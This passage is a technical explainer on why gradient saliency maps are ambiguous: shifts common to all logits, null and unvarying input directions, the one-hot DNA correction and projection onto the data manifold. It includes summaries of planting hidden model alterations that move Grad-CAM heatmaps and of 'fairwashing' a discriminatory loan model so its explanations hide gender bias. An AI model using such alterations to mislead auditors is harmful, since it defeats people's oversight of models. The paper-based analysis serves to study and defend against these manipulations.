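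Adding the same function g(x) to all the logits is also the only change to them that preserves the predictions. Since log pᵢ = fᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), two networks with equal probabilities have logits that differ by the same amount for every class. The predictions therefore determine the differences between logit gradients but leave one vector, ∇g, undetermined. For example, choosing g = −f₁ makes the first logit zero everywhere, so its saliency map is blank, and changes every other logit to fᵢ − f₁.

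In the three-class network, subtracting 5h₁ from every logit changes the gradient of the first logit from (1, 0, 1) to (−4, 0, 1). At the point where the probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), raising h₁ still increases the probability of the first class at a rate of 0.21, and the loss gradient is still (−0.3, 0.2, 0). The −4 therefore does not show that h₁ counts against the first class.

The model's predictions also don't determine the null directions of a single logit. If v is a null direction of every logit, adding g(x) = v · x to every logit gives each one a slope of ‖v‖² along v, although v is still null for every probability. Conversely, adding g(x) = c · x − f₁(x) to every logit, for a fixed vector c, turns the first logit into c · x, so every direction orthogonal to c is null for that logit, whatever the network predicts.

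### A heatmap of the wrong place

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) made such an alteration to a real image classifier and studied its effect on Grad-CAM, a widely used method for producing heatmaps. The last convolutional layer of an image network outputs small maps called channels, each showing where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the gradient of a class's score with respect to that channel, averaged over all positions. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero. The original method uses the logit as the score, though some implementations use the probability.

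Lerma and Lucas modified a VGG19 classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They summed the activations in the upper left corner of its last pooling layer over all channels, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit, which left the probabilities unchanged. Before the change, the Grad-CAM heatmaps for a soccer ball and a dog covered those objects. Afterwards, Grad-CAM on the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image regardless of the class, while Grad-CAM on the probabilities gave the same heatmaps as before.

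The standard formula averages over positions, so the added term gives every channel the same extra weight. This should brighten the map wherever the total activation is high, which is not quite the same as a bright corner. The exact picture may therefore depend on how Lerma and Lucas implemented the method. Either way, the added term is the same for every class, so it does not affect the predictions.

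Further training would not undo the change. The loss does not depend on the added term, so the loss's derivative with respect to that term is zero, and the original weights receive the same updates in both networks. Lerma and Lucas point out that someone with access to a model repository could plant such a change, and that it would be hard to notice because the outputs are identical. They distinguish this from a classifier that recognises horses by a watermark in the photographs. A heatmap that highlights the watermark correctly shows a fault in that classifier, whereas in the altered network the model is sound and the heatmap is wrong.

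In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) give a simpler version for class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. CAM uses the last layer's weights as the channel weights. Adding the same δ to the weights from one channel to all the classes leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds δ times that channel to every heatmap. A large negative δ can turn a positive weight negative, and the region that the channel highlighted then disappears from the map.

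### Why ordinary logit gradients look informative

Ordinary networks have had no such term added to their logits, and their logit gradients look informative. Srinivas and Fleuret cite studies in which gradient-based importance scores helped predict how a model responds to larger changes in an image. Although the predictions do not determine g, the architecture, initial weights and optimiser together select one possible g, which could be harmless or even useful.

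Srinivas and Fleuret accept that this needs explaining, and their hypothesis is that a classifier contains an implicit model of the images themselves. Suppose that exp(fᵢ(x))/Z, where Z is a constant, is the probability density of the image x occurring together with class i. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class i given x is then exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), which is softmax. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

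∇fᵢ = ∇log p(i | x) + ∇log p(x).

The first term is the loss gradient with its sign reversed, so the predictions fix it. The second term, which cancels in the softmax, describes how the model's implied density of images changes with x. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies this density by exp(g(x)), up to a constant, and leaves the predictions unchanged. In the three-class example, where the hidden vector h takes the place of the image, the first term is (0.3, −0.2, 0) and the second is (0.7, 0.2, 1), which add up to the logit gradient (1, 0, 1).

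The second term dominates when the network is confident. With probabilities of 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, the two terms for the first class's logit weight the three logit gradients by (0.002, −0.001, −0.001) and (0.998, 0.001, 0.001). If the implied density resembles the true density of images of each class, the logit gradient will highlight the features that make an image typical of its class. It could then look sensible to a person while containing little information about how the network tells classes apart.

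### Tests on CIFAR-100

To test the hypothesis, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was a standard classifier. The second added score matching, a training term that pulls the gradient of the model's log density towards that of the data. Integration by parts turns this aim into minimising the average of

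trace(∇²fᵢ) + ½‖∇fᵢ‖²,

which requires neither Z nor the true density. The third version, anti-score-matching, pushed the trace up instead, to make the implied density worse. The fourth penalised only the squared length of the logit gradient.

They then generated images from each version by adjusting random inputs to raise one logit. The GAN-test score is the accuracy of a separately trained classifier at recognising the intended class in these images.

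| Version | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | GAN-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty only | 76.60% | 80.07% |

To test the gradients as explanations, they set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean value. If those pixels are unimportant, the network should still classify the image correctly. The score-matched and gradient-penalised versions kept the highest accuracy, and the anti-score-matched version had the lowest. Since the first two might just cope better with damaged images, a second test used each version's gradients to choose the pixels but always used the standard network to classify the altered images. The gradients of the same two versions again gave the highest accuracy, and results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

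In these experiments, changing the implied density during training also changed the quality of the gradients, for better or worse, but this does not establish that density is the cause. The improvement might come from smoother gradients, because the gradient penalty, one of the two terms in score matching, gave a higher GAN-test score by itself than the full objective did. In a wider search over settings, score matching reached a GAN-test score of 85.64% with 75.37% accuracy, but changing one setting tenfold lowered the score to 63.96%.

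The hypothesis was meant to explain the standard network, but the evidence is weakest there. That network's implied density was higher for images with added noise than for real ones, which is hard to reconcile with a good model of images. Srinivas and Fleuret also say they cannot explain why ordinary training would align the two densities. In the second pixel test, the gradients of the two regularised versions identified unimportant pixels for the standard network better than its own gradients did. The test therefore probably measures which pixels matter for the task more than how a particular network uses them.

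Srinivas and Fleuret also criticise versions of the pixel test that measure the change in a logit. That change includes g(x′) − g(x), where x′ is the altered image, so the test has the same ambiguity as the gradients it is meant to check. They recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) later compared logit gradients with independent estimates of the gradient of the data's log density from diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise). The gradients of standard classifiers looked quite different from these estimates. As training made classifiers more robust to small changes in the image, the similarity grew, peaked at moderate robustness, and then fell as further robustness reduced accuracy. This supports the density reading for moderately robust networks but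 not for standard ones.

Srinivas and colleagues also revise the explanation, proposing that gradients look sensible when they follow the parts of an image that distinguish the classes, not the whole image. They prove that an ideal classifier's gradient is zero in parts of the image that are independent of the class, such as an uninformative background. But the proof uses the gradient of the log-probability, where anything common to all classes cancels. The gradient of a logit could still be nonzero in the background, and the experiments used logit gradients.

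### What the common shift contains in trained networks

An earlier study, *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), gives more direct evidence about g. The researchers trained an image generator to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from a classifier's logits alone, then added the same constant to every logit and generated the image again. If the common shift held no information about the image, responding to it would not have helped the generator reconstruct photographs.

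For a robust classifier, trained on images with small adversarial changes, shifts between −0.3 and 0.3 mainly altered the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. In one hockey scene, large shifts also merged three players into one. The effect was weaker for a standard classifier, where positive shifts changed some colours and large negative ones removed content.

Teterwak and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They brightened or darkened photographs and found the single shift that best accounted for the change in the logits. In the robust network, this shift changed steadily with brightness. In the standard network, the relation was weaker and reversed at high brightness. Sharpness was related to the shift in both networks, but much more strongly in the robust one.

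Because the common shift does not affect the loss, they attribute these patterns to a bias of the training procedure. So g is far from random in the robust network, but part of each logit gradient describes brightness and sharpness, which affect every logit equally and cancel in the softmax.

### Gradients that the predictions do fix

If the common shift cancels in a score, the predictions determine that score's gradient. The table gives four such scores for the first class of the three-class network, with the plain logit for comparison. The second network is the one with 5h₁ subtracted from every logit.

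| Score | Compares the first class with | Gradient, first network | Gradient, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | nothing | (1, 0, 1) | (−4, 0, 1) |
| Difference of two logits | the second class | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| Centred logit | the average class | (⅔, −⅓, 0) | (⅔, −⅓, 0) |
| Log-probability | all classes, by probability | (0.3, −0.2, 0) | (0.3, −0.2, 0) |
| Log-odds, log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) | the other classes, by probability | (1, −⅔, 0) | (1, −⅔, 0) |

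The difference between two logits equals log(p₁/p₂). It suits a question about two particular classes, but it ignores all the others, and the result depends on which alternative the analyst picks. A centred logit, which is the logit minus the average of all the logits, avoids this choice, but in a classifier with 1,000 classes most of the logits in that average belong to classes that were never plausible for the image.

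*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) compared these options while repeating experiments from Wang and Wang (2022). For each of nine pre-trained networks, the pixels of ImageNet photographs were changed slightly along each gradient. Moving along the plain logit gradient or the contrast with the average class raised the logit, while moving along the contrast with the strongest rival or Wang and Wang's weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues remark that this is expected, since following the gradient of a probability should raise that probability.

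In a network trained further to recognise bird species, heatmaps from the plain logit and from its contrast with the average class were almost identical. This fits the earlier point that weight decay shrinks the average row of the last weight matrix, so centring has little to remove. The result supports the objection that ordinary networks do not contain a large misleading shift. But it also means centring will not make a logit gradient a good explanation of the prediction, because the centred gradient still leaves out the strongest competing classes.

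Wang and Wang's weighted contrast subtracts the other classes' gradients in proportion to their probabilities, giving the gradient of the log-odds. It made the most difference when two classes had similar probabilities. On bird photographs where the second class had a probability above 10%, that class's average share of the top two classes' probability was 0.288. When Eriksson and colleagues kept only the regions that Grad-CAM marked as favouring the second class and blurred the rest, this share rose to 0.461 with logits and 0.759 with the weighted contrast. Where one class dominated, keeping the regions that favoured it gave almost the same share with either method (0.981 and 0.979).

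Oh and Noh instead train a second output layer in which each class has its own sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−s)). Each probability then determines its score s, so adding the same amount to every score would change the probabilities. With this layer, the share of ImageNet photographs that Grad-CAM classified and located correctly rose from 37.0% to 44.7% in VGG-16, but fell by less than one percentage point in two other networks. The method also discards negative channel weights. For class activation mapping in ResNet-50, the share was 47.7% with the old layer, 39.8% with the new layer if negative weights were kept, and 49.4% if they were discarded. The new layer is a separate classifier, so its heatmaps do not necessarily explain the softmax prediction.

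### Why many practitioners still use logits

Gradients taken after softmax shrink when the model is confident. The derivative of a class's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − pᵢ, which is 0.3 at a probability of 0.7 but 0.002 at 0.998. *GAUGE* (2026), which scores pieces of evidence in classifiers that combine several kinds of data, avoids this by using the logit of the predicted class. The derivative of a logit with respect to itself is always 1, so any shift common to all the logits also affects the scores in full.

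Within one image, the shrinkage rescales a map but does not change the ranking of its pixels. It matters when a method compares scores across images, or when the gradient is so small that numerical noise obscures it. The log-odds avoid both the shrinkage and the common shift. Their gradient is the log-probability gradient divided by 1 − pᵢ, so in the three-class example, at probabilities of 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, it is (1, −½, 0). Computing the log-odds directly from the logits, as fᵢ minus the log of the sum of the exponentials of the other logits, avoids dividing by a number that may have rounded to zero.

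Lerma and Lucas suggest using logits for Grad-CAM, which evaluates the gradient at one input, and probabilities for integrated gradients and other methods that follow a path of inputs, since the gradient is unlikely to vanish along the whole path. They also tried log-probabilities with Grad-CAM, and the maps were barely distinguishable from those for probabilities. This is expected, since the gradients of pᵢ and log pᵢ at a single input differ only by the factor pᵢ. That factor varies along a path, and in their example, switching between probabilities and log-probabilities did affect a path-based version of Grad-CAM.

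### Loss gradients can also be altered

Srinivas and Fleuret do not consider the loss gradient a safe replacement for the logit gradient. They add a ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss. This changes the loss by at most ε but its slope by up to mε, and m can be arbitrarily large. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while its derivative with respect to a pixel can change by up to 10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each ripple is about 0.0006 wide, less than the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file.

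This weakness is milder than that of logit gradients, because two networks with exactly the same predictions throughout an open region have the same loss gradients there, while their logit gradients can differ by any amount. The ripple changes the loss gradients only because it slightly changes the predictions. It would make the loss steep along a null direction at most inputs, so a gradient-based test would reject that direction. The losses at x and x + tv would still be almost equal for a large step t, because the ripple can change their difference by at most 2ε.

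## Directions in which the data never vary

Two networks with equal predictions are guaranteed to have equal loss gradients only where the predictions agree throughout an open region, and training data often do not fill one. Suppose the top left pixel is black, with value 0, in every image in a set of handwritten digits. No image shows how a network should respond when that pixel is brighter, so two networks can give the same logits on every image and still have different derivatives with respect to that pixel. The pixel's axis is an unvarying data direction, meaning that the inputs do not differ along it.

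Whether a direction is unvarying depends on the data and whether it is null depends on the network, so a direction can be either, both or neither.

| | The data vary along v | The data never vary along v |
|---|---|---|
| The output responds along v | A central pixel that is dark in a 0 and bright in an 8 | The black corner pixel, if its first-layer weights still have their random initial values |
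| The output does not respond along v | The direction (1, −1, 1) in the two-unit network, with independent inputs | The black corner pixel, if its first-layer weights are all zero |

The data alone cannot confirm the last case. Let F(x) = x₁ + x₂², with x₂ = 0 throughout the data. The slope along x₂ is zero at every data point, so (0, 1) is a null direction of a Gram matrix computed from the data, but the output changes when x₂ moves away from zero. The earlier proof that zero slope implies constant output applies only when the inputs fill an open set. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from the weights or from inputs outside the data.

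Braun and colleagues similarly divide the input directions of two-layer linear networks trained to the lowest possible error into those that occur in the training data and matter for the task, those that occur but are irrelevant, and those that never occur. Training fixes the network's overall response along the relevant directions, makes it zero along the irrelevant ones and leaves it arbitrary along the unobserved ones. They call the unobserved directions "null", although the output can respond strongly along them. The irrelevant directions are the ones that training turns into null directions of the gradient.

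### Why training leaves the gradient arbitrary

Let the first layer compute pre-activations z = Wx plus biases, and let δ(x) be the vector of derivatives of the loss on input x with respect to z. By the chain rule, the derivative of that loss with respect to the weight wⱼᵢ is δⱼxᵢ. A gradient step of size η therefore changes the weights by

ΔW = −η Σₓ δ(x) xᵀ,

where the sum runs over the training inputs in the step. Multiplying both sides by a fixed direction v gives

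ΔW v = −η Σₓ δ(x) (x · v).

If x · v is zero for every training input, the right-hand side is zero, so the vector Wv keeps its initial value throughout training. Its entries are the changes in each pre-activation per unit step along v.

For the corner pixel, Wv is the column of weights that connect the pixel to the first layer. In the digit network, these weights are 1,000 random numbers, one for each first-layer unit. The derivative of the output with respect to the pixel combines these numbers with the gradients backpropagated from the trained layers above. It can be as large as the derivative for a pixel that matters, and it differs from image to image, so a saliency map does not show that it is meaningless.

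The linear model F(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows the effect. Let x₂ be 0 in all the data and let the target be 2x₁. Training from the weights (0.3, −0.2) ends at (2, −0.2), and training from (0.3, 0.5) ends at (2, 0.5). The two models agree on all the data, but the derivative of F with respect to x₂ is negative in the first and positive in the second.

In addition to the update from the loss, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the decay strength. With η and λ both 0.01, the unused weights need about 46,000 steps to shrink to 1% of their initial size. The Adam optimiser does not change the corner pixel's weights, because their derivatives are zero. If v mixes several inputs, Adam can change Wv because it scales each weight's update separately.

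An input can also be constant without being zero. For example, subtracting the average brightness of the whole dataset from every pixel turns a constant black pixel into a constant negative one. If x · v equals the same number c for every input, ΔWv is c times the change in the biases, so training changes the weights along v, but they act only as a second set of biases. Suppose F(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, with x₂ always 1 and the target 2x₁ + 1. To fit the data, w₂ and b only need to sum to 1. Both receive the same updates, so w₂ − b keeps its initial value. If b starts at 0, an initial w₂ of −0.2 leads to w₂ = 0.4 and b = 0.6, while an initial w₂ of 0.5 leads to w₂ = 0.75 and b = 0.25. The derivative with respect to x₂ again depends on arbitrary initial values, even though training has changed it.

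The same algebra applies at a hidden layer, with activations in place of x. Bushnaq and colleagues show that each linear dependence among a layer's activations frees as many weight directions as the next layer has units, and the weights can change by any amount along these directions without affecting the outputs on the data. The weight freedom from a null direction is less certain, because a zero slope at the data points does not rule out a change in the output after a large step. Hidden activations also change as the earlier layers train, so a direction in which they do not vary at the end of training may have varied earlier, and the weights along it may have moved from their initial values. The interaction basis that Bushnaq and colleagues propose for hidden layers leaves out both the directions in which the activations do not vary and the null directions.

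### One-hot DNA sequences

Networks in genomics usually take DNA as input in one-hot form. Each position has four entries, one each for the nucleotides A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the nucleotide present and zeros elsewhere. The four entries always sum to 1, so the data never vary along (1, 1, 1, 1) at any position. A sequence of 200 nucleotides has 800 entries and 200 such directions.

Adding a number to all four weights at one position and subtracting it from the unit's bias leaves the pre-activation unchanged for every sequence, but changes the four derivatives through that unit by equal amounts. Because the four inputs sum to 1, plain gradient descent changes the sum of the four weights by the same amount as the bias. In a fully connected first layer, this holds at every position, so the difference between the weight sums at any two positions keeps its random initial value.

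Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this component by subtracting the mean of the four derivatives at each position:

corrected Gₗₐ = Gₗₐ − ¼ Σₐ Gₗₐ,

where Gₗₐ is the derivative for nucleotide a at position l. This is the projection of the gradient onto the plane in which the data lie. The unit vector perpendicular to the plane is n = (½, ½, ½, ½), and each entry of (G · n)n equals the mean of the four derivatives.

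Suppose the derivatives for A, C, G and T at one position are (0.9, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4). Subtracting their mean, 0.6, gives corrected values of (0.3, −0.1, 0, −0.2). If the sequence has a T there, gradient times input is 0.4 before the correction and −0.2 after it, so the T's attributed contribution to the prediction changes from positive to negative. The correction does not change the estimated effect of a mutation. To first order, replacing T with A adds 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 to the output, and the corrected values also give 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5.

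Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 nucleotides, in which they had planted short patterns called motifs so that the right answer was known. Positive sequences contained three to five motifs from a small core set, and negative ones contained motifs from a larger background set. They trained four convolutional networks, two shallow and two deep, 50 times each from different random weights. They compared saliency maps, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients (integrated gradients averaged over several baselines) with the planted motifs. They measured the cosine similarity between the attribution map and the true motif pattern. They also used the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves to measure how well gradient times input separated motif positions from background.

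The correction consistently improved the maps on these measures, and Majdandzic and colleagues describe the gains as substantial. For saliency maps, however, the gain in cosine similarity follows from how they built the reference. They subtracted 0.25 from the true nucleotide probabilities, so the four reference values at each position sum to zero. Removing the mean from the gradient therefore leaves its dot product with the reference unchanged and cannot lengthen the gradient, so a positive cosine similarity cannot fall. The correction does not guarantee the same for the other two measures, so they are better evidence.

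They also measured the angle between the gradient and the plane of the data. In the example above it is about 73°. In a typical map, the angle was above 60° at 5–15% of positions, above 45° at 10–20% and above 30° at 20–40%. Randomly directed gradients in four dimensions would exceed these angles at about 6%, 18% and 39% of positions, so the measurements give little evidence for Majdandzic and colleagues' conclusion that the learned functions largely align with the plane even though training does not require it. Larger initial weights produced larger gradient components off the plane, as the derivation from the weight updates predicts.

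The correct saliency map for real DNA is unknown, so Majdandzic and colleagues used the average map of 50 networks as a substitute, on data about where particular proteins bind. After the correction, positions with larger angles moved closer to that average. Random components differ between networks and mostly cancel in an average, so this result confirms that the removed part is not reproducible, but it is weaker evidence that the corrected maps are biologically more accurate. The correction rarely made a map look worse, and it had the most effect where all four derivatives had the same sign. It does not remove noise from other sources. Methods that replace one nucleotide with another and rerun the network do not need the correction, because every input they use is a valid sequence.

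At the logits, by contrast, the all-ones direction is null. Softmax makes the loss gradient's component in that direction exactly zero, so subtracting the mean would change nothing. The probabilities that softmax produces are like one-hot data in that they sum to 1 and so never vary along the all-ones direction, but the loss gradient with respect to them can have a component in that direction. For example, with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the first class true, the gradient of the loss −log p₁ with respect to the probabilities is (−1.43, 0, 0), whose entries do not sum to zero.

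### Networks trained on a linear subspace

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) shows how large the leftover gradient is when the data miss many directions, for a two-layer ReLU network with d inputs, m hidden units and no biases. The data lie in a linear subspace with ℓ dimensions perpendicular to it. The first-layer weights start as independent normal variables with variance 1/d. Gradient descent on a logistic loss trains only these weights, and each output weight stays fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m.

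At any input in the subspace where k units are active, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data has length at least

√(kℓ / (2md)),

with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16) over the random initial weights. The proof starts from the fact that training never changes the perpendicular part of the weights. That part also has no influence on which units are active, since the data have no perpendicular component. The perpendicular gradient is therefore a sum of k independent random vectors, each with an average squared length of ℓ/(md), so its own average squared length is kℓ/(md). The theorem turns this average into a bound that holds with high probability.

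With 784 inputs, data confined to 32 dimensions and half the units active, the lower bound is 0.49, and a matching upper bound from the same paper is 0.98. A perpendicular step of length 1 can therefore change the output by between 0.49 and 0.98 to first order. Such a step is small compared with the length of an image, which is about 28 if typical pixel values are around 1. The bound does not depend on the number of training examples, so more data from the same subspace would not reduce the perpendicular gradient.

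Even where the gradient is large, a small step may not change the predicted class, because units can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove separately that moving along one fixed perpendicular direction can flip the prediction at any input in the subspace, though the step size depends on the input. This theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). With 784 inputs, no network with more than three hidden units meets that condition. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a limitation of their proof technique, and the bound on the gradient does not require it.

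They also show how to shrink the gradient perpendicular to the data's subspace. Dividing the initial weights by ten divides this gradient by ten, and T steps of weight decay multiply it by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ. In an experiment that did not meet the theorems' assumptions, they trained three-layer networks on digit images projected onto 32 dimensions, then searched for the smallest change to each of 200 images that would alter the network's prediction. When the first layer's initial weights were smaller, it took a larger perpendicular change to alter the prediction, but the size of the change needed within the subspace was almost the same.

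Real images fit the assumption only approximately. Melamed and colleagues found that 153 directions account for 95% of the variance in the MNIST digits, and 216 do so for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 entries. The data generally still vary a little in the remaining directions, so training still updates the weights along them, usually slowly. If the data lie on a curved surface, the perpendicular directions also change from point to point, a case that Melamed and colleagues leave as an open problem.

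### Explanations altered off the data

Someone with access to a model can choose its gradient in any direction where training does not fix it. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that uses logistic regression to decide on loans. The first input is gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and the second is income. The weights are (0.9, 0.1), so the model discriminates heavily against women, and the gradient of its score shows this.

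The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become (0.9, 400.1, −1000). Gender's weight is still 0.9, but its share of the total absolute weight falls from 90% to about 0.06%. An explanation that reports relative importance would therefore show a decision based almost entirely on income and taxes.

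The score in this example is the log-odds of approval. Adding the same term to every logit does not change its gradient, but adding terms that are zero on the data can, because these terms can differ between classes. They can also change the gradients of log-probabilities and differences of logits.

Anders and colleagues prove a general version for data on a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the input. For any classifier, there is a second one that agrees with it everywhere on the manifold and has any chosen derivatives in the directions perpendicular to the manifold. Because most directions are perpendicular, the second classifier's gradient can come close to almost any target map.

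They could not write down this second classifier for image networks, so they trained it. Starting from a trained network, they minimised the sum of the difference between the new and original outputs and the difference between the new explanations and a picture of the number 42. On test images, the explanations closely resembled the 42. Accuracy fell by at most 0.24 percentage points on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks therefore did not match the originals exactly, and part of the change in their explanations may come from changes in their outputs on the data.

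The problem also arises when no network has been trained to deceive. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) constructs two models that agree on all possible data, where one ignores a variable and the other responds to it only on inputs outside the data. Saliency, integrated gradients, a version of integrated gradients for time series and SmoothGrad all gave the variable a non-zero score in the second model. The paper counts these scores as errors, which is right if the question is which variables drive predictions on real data. But the scores correctly describe the function, and they matter to anyone concerned about inputs that an attacker has altered.

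### Projecting gradients onto the data

A remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient along which the data vary. If q₁, …, q_r are perpendicular unit vectors that span the differences between inputs, the projected gradient is

Pg = Σᵢ (qᵢ · g) qᵢ.

Using differences between inputs instead of the inputs themselves ensures that a constant non-zero pixel counts as unvarying. In the loan example, both sets of weights project to (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and gender again has the largest entry. The projection sets the corner pixel's derivative to zero, and for one-hot DNA it subtracts the mean of the four derivatives.

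If the data lie on a curved surface, the projection has to use the tangent space at each point, which is the set of directions in which the data can move from that point. For example, the functions x₁ and x₁ + (x₁² + x₂² − 1) are equal on the unit circle, but their gradients at (0, 1) are (1, 0) and (1, 2). The tangent direction there is (1, 0), so both gradients project to (1, 0). The circle as a whole varies in every direction in the plane, so a single projection for all inputs would remove nothing.

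One-hot encoding and a known tax rule give the span exactly, but for images the analyst has to estimate it. As with sampled gradients, too few samples make some directions look constant when they are not. With 500 images, at least 285 of the 784 directions in pixel space appear not to vary. With enough images, most directions vary a little, and the analyst has to choose a threshold. Dropping low-variance directions can remove the whole explanation, because the correct class may depend on the sign of an input that barely varies.

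Anders and colleagues estimated a tangent space at each image. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, they fitted a 30-dimensional plane to the image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 images have no neighbours similar enough for this, so Anders and colleagues trained autoencoders, which compress an image to a short code and then reconstruct it. They used the directions in which the reconstruction changes most as the code changes. The autoencoder method took about 48 hours on four GPUs. They prove that it gives the right tangent space only for an autoencoder that reconstructs every image perfectly.

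After projection, the original and altered networks had similar explanations. Networks trained specifically to alter the projected explanations changed them much less than other networks had changed the unprojected explanations. However, the protection depends on the accuracy of the estimate, and the auditor has a second model to check. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) raises the same objection to methods that use a generative model to keep altered inputs realistic.

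Estimated tangent spaces can also be used to measure how much of a gradient lies along the data. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) took the tangent space from an image generator and computed the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient and its projection onto that space. The gradients often aligned poorly with the data. Such cosines should be compared with that of a random vector, which also has some component along the data. For a 30-dimensional tangent space in 784 dimensions, a random vector's cosine is typically about √(30/784), or 0.2.

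For integrated gradients, projecting at the final input is not enough, because the straight path from the baseline can leave the data manifold. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes two earlier approaches to this problem. One replaces the straight line with the shortest path along the manifold, and the other chooses the baseline so that the attributions align with the tangent space. Both rely on an estimate of the data's geometry.

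Projecting gradients onto a fixed span also creates fixed linear relations. After the correction for one-hot DNA, the four derivatives at every position sum to zero in any network, including an untrained one. A search for null directions therefore has to use the uncorrected gradients, or it will find the directions that the analyst removed.

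## Finding and removing null directions in trained networks

An analyst can use a narrow layer, a dead unit or a symmetry to prove that a network has null directions. The search for any others has to start from sampled gradients and takes five steps.

1. Choose the input (pixels, or the activations of one layer) and the outputs to differentiate. Log-probabilities and centred logits are safer outputs than plain logits, whose gradients include an arbitrary common shift.
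2. Compute the Jacobian at each of N inputs. With K outputs, this takes K backward passes per input.
3. Stack the Jacobians into one matrix with NK rows and n columns, and compute its singular value decomposition. This gives n perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, each with a singular value. The square of a singular value, divided by N, is the average squared derivative along its vector, summed over the outputs.
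4. Choose a threshold, and set aside the vectors whose singular values fall below it.
5. Take inputs that played no part in the earlier steps, move them along the vectors set aside, and measure how much the outputs change.

The length of the move in the last step should suit the data. One choice takes two held-out inputs x and x′ and gives x the component that x′ has along the unit vector v:

x + (v · x′ − v · x) v.

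This component then stays within its range in the data, although its combination with the rest of x may never occur there. The analyst should also change all the candidate components together, because small effects add up. If 500 candidates each account for 0.02% of the total average squared gradient, together they account for 10%.

Computing the Jacobians is expensive in a transformer, because an activation at one token position can affect the outputs at every later position. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, reduce the cost with random signs. They multiply an output feature's values at the T positions by independent signs φ₁, …, φ_T, each +1 or −1, and differentiate the sum. For any numbers a₁, …, a_T,

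E[(φ₁a₁ + … + φ_T a_T)²] = a₁² + … + a_T²,

because the cross terms average to zero. One backward pass can therefore stand in for T passes. The error was usually small compared with the error from using a finite dataset, but it was large when they combined different output features in the same way. A true null direction always survives this shortcut, since it is orthogonal to the gradient of any signed sum of the outputs.

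### The Jacobian of a single prompt

A language model's Jacobian at one prompt can be close to low rank, but inspecting it is not a substitute for stacking Jacobians from many inputs. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) differentiated several open-weight models while holding their input-dependent factors, such as attention weights, gates and normalisation scales, at their values for one prompt. Multiplying the input embeddings by the resulting matrix reproduces the model's output for that prompt almost exactly, and a few singular values dominate the matrix.

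A low-rank Jacobian at every prompt does not imply a direction that is null at every prompt. The function F(x) = x₁x₂ has the gradient (x₂, x₁), so its Jacobian has rank 1 at every input except the origin. For independent standard normal inputs, its gradient Gram matrix is the identity, so no direction is null at every input. If 10 directions matter at each prompt in a residual stream with 4,096 entries, the other 4,086 are null at that prompt. If the 10 directions differ enough between prompts, 410 prompts are enough to span the whole space.

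Holding factors fixed can also make a direction look null when it is not, as freezing the normalisation scale did for entropy neurons. Stacking does not solve this. Suppose x₂ in the same function acts as a gate on x₁, and the analyst freezes it before differentiating. The resulting gradient is (x₂, 0), and its dot product with the input, x₂x₁, equals the output. This gradient is orthogonal to (0, 1) at every input, even though the output depends on x₂. A search for null directions therefore needs the ordinary Jacobian, which lets every factor change.

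### Why the small singular values are rarely zero

Training seldom produces exact zeros, because weight decay only shrinks unused weights toward zero and training noise can move them away again. Bushnaq and colleagues treat a trained network as an algorithm plus noise left over from incomplete training. They cite transformers trained on modular addition, where deleting some parts lowers the loss.

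Even a very weak unit can remove an exact null direction. Adding a third unit to the two-unit network gives

F(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₂ + x₃) + 0.01 ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃).

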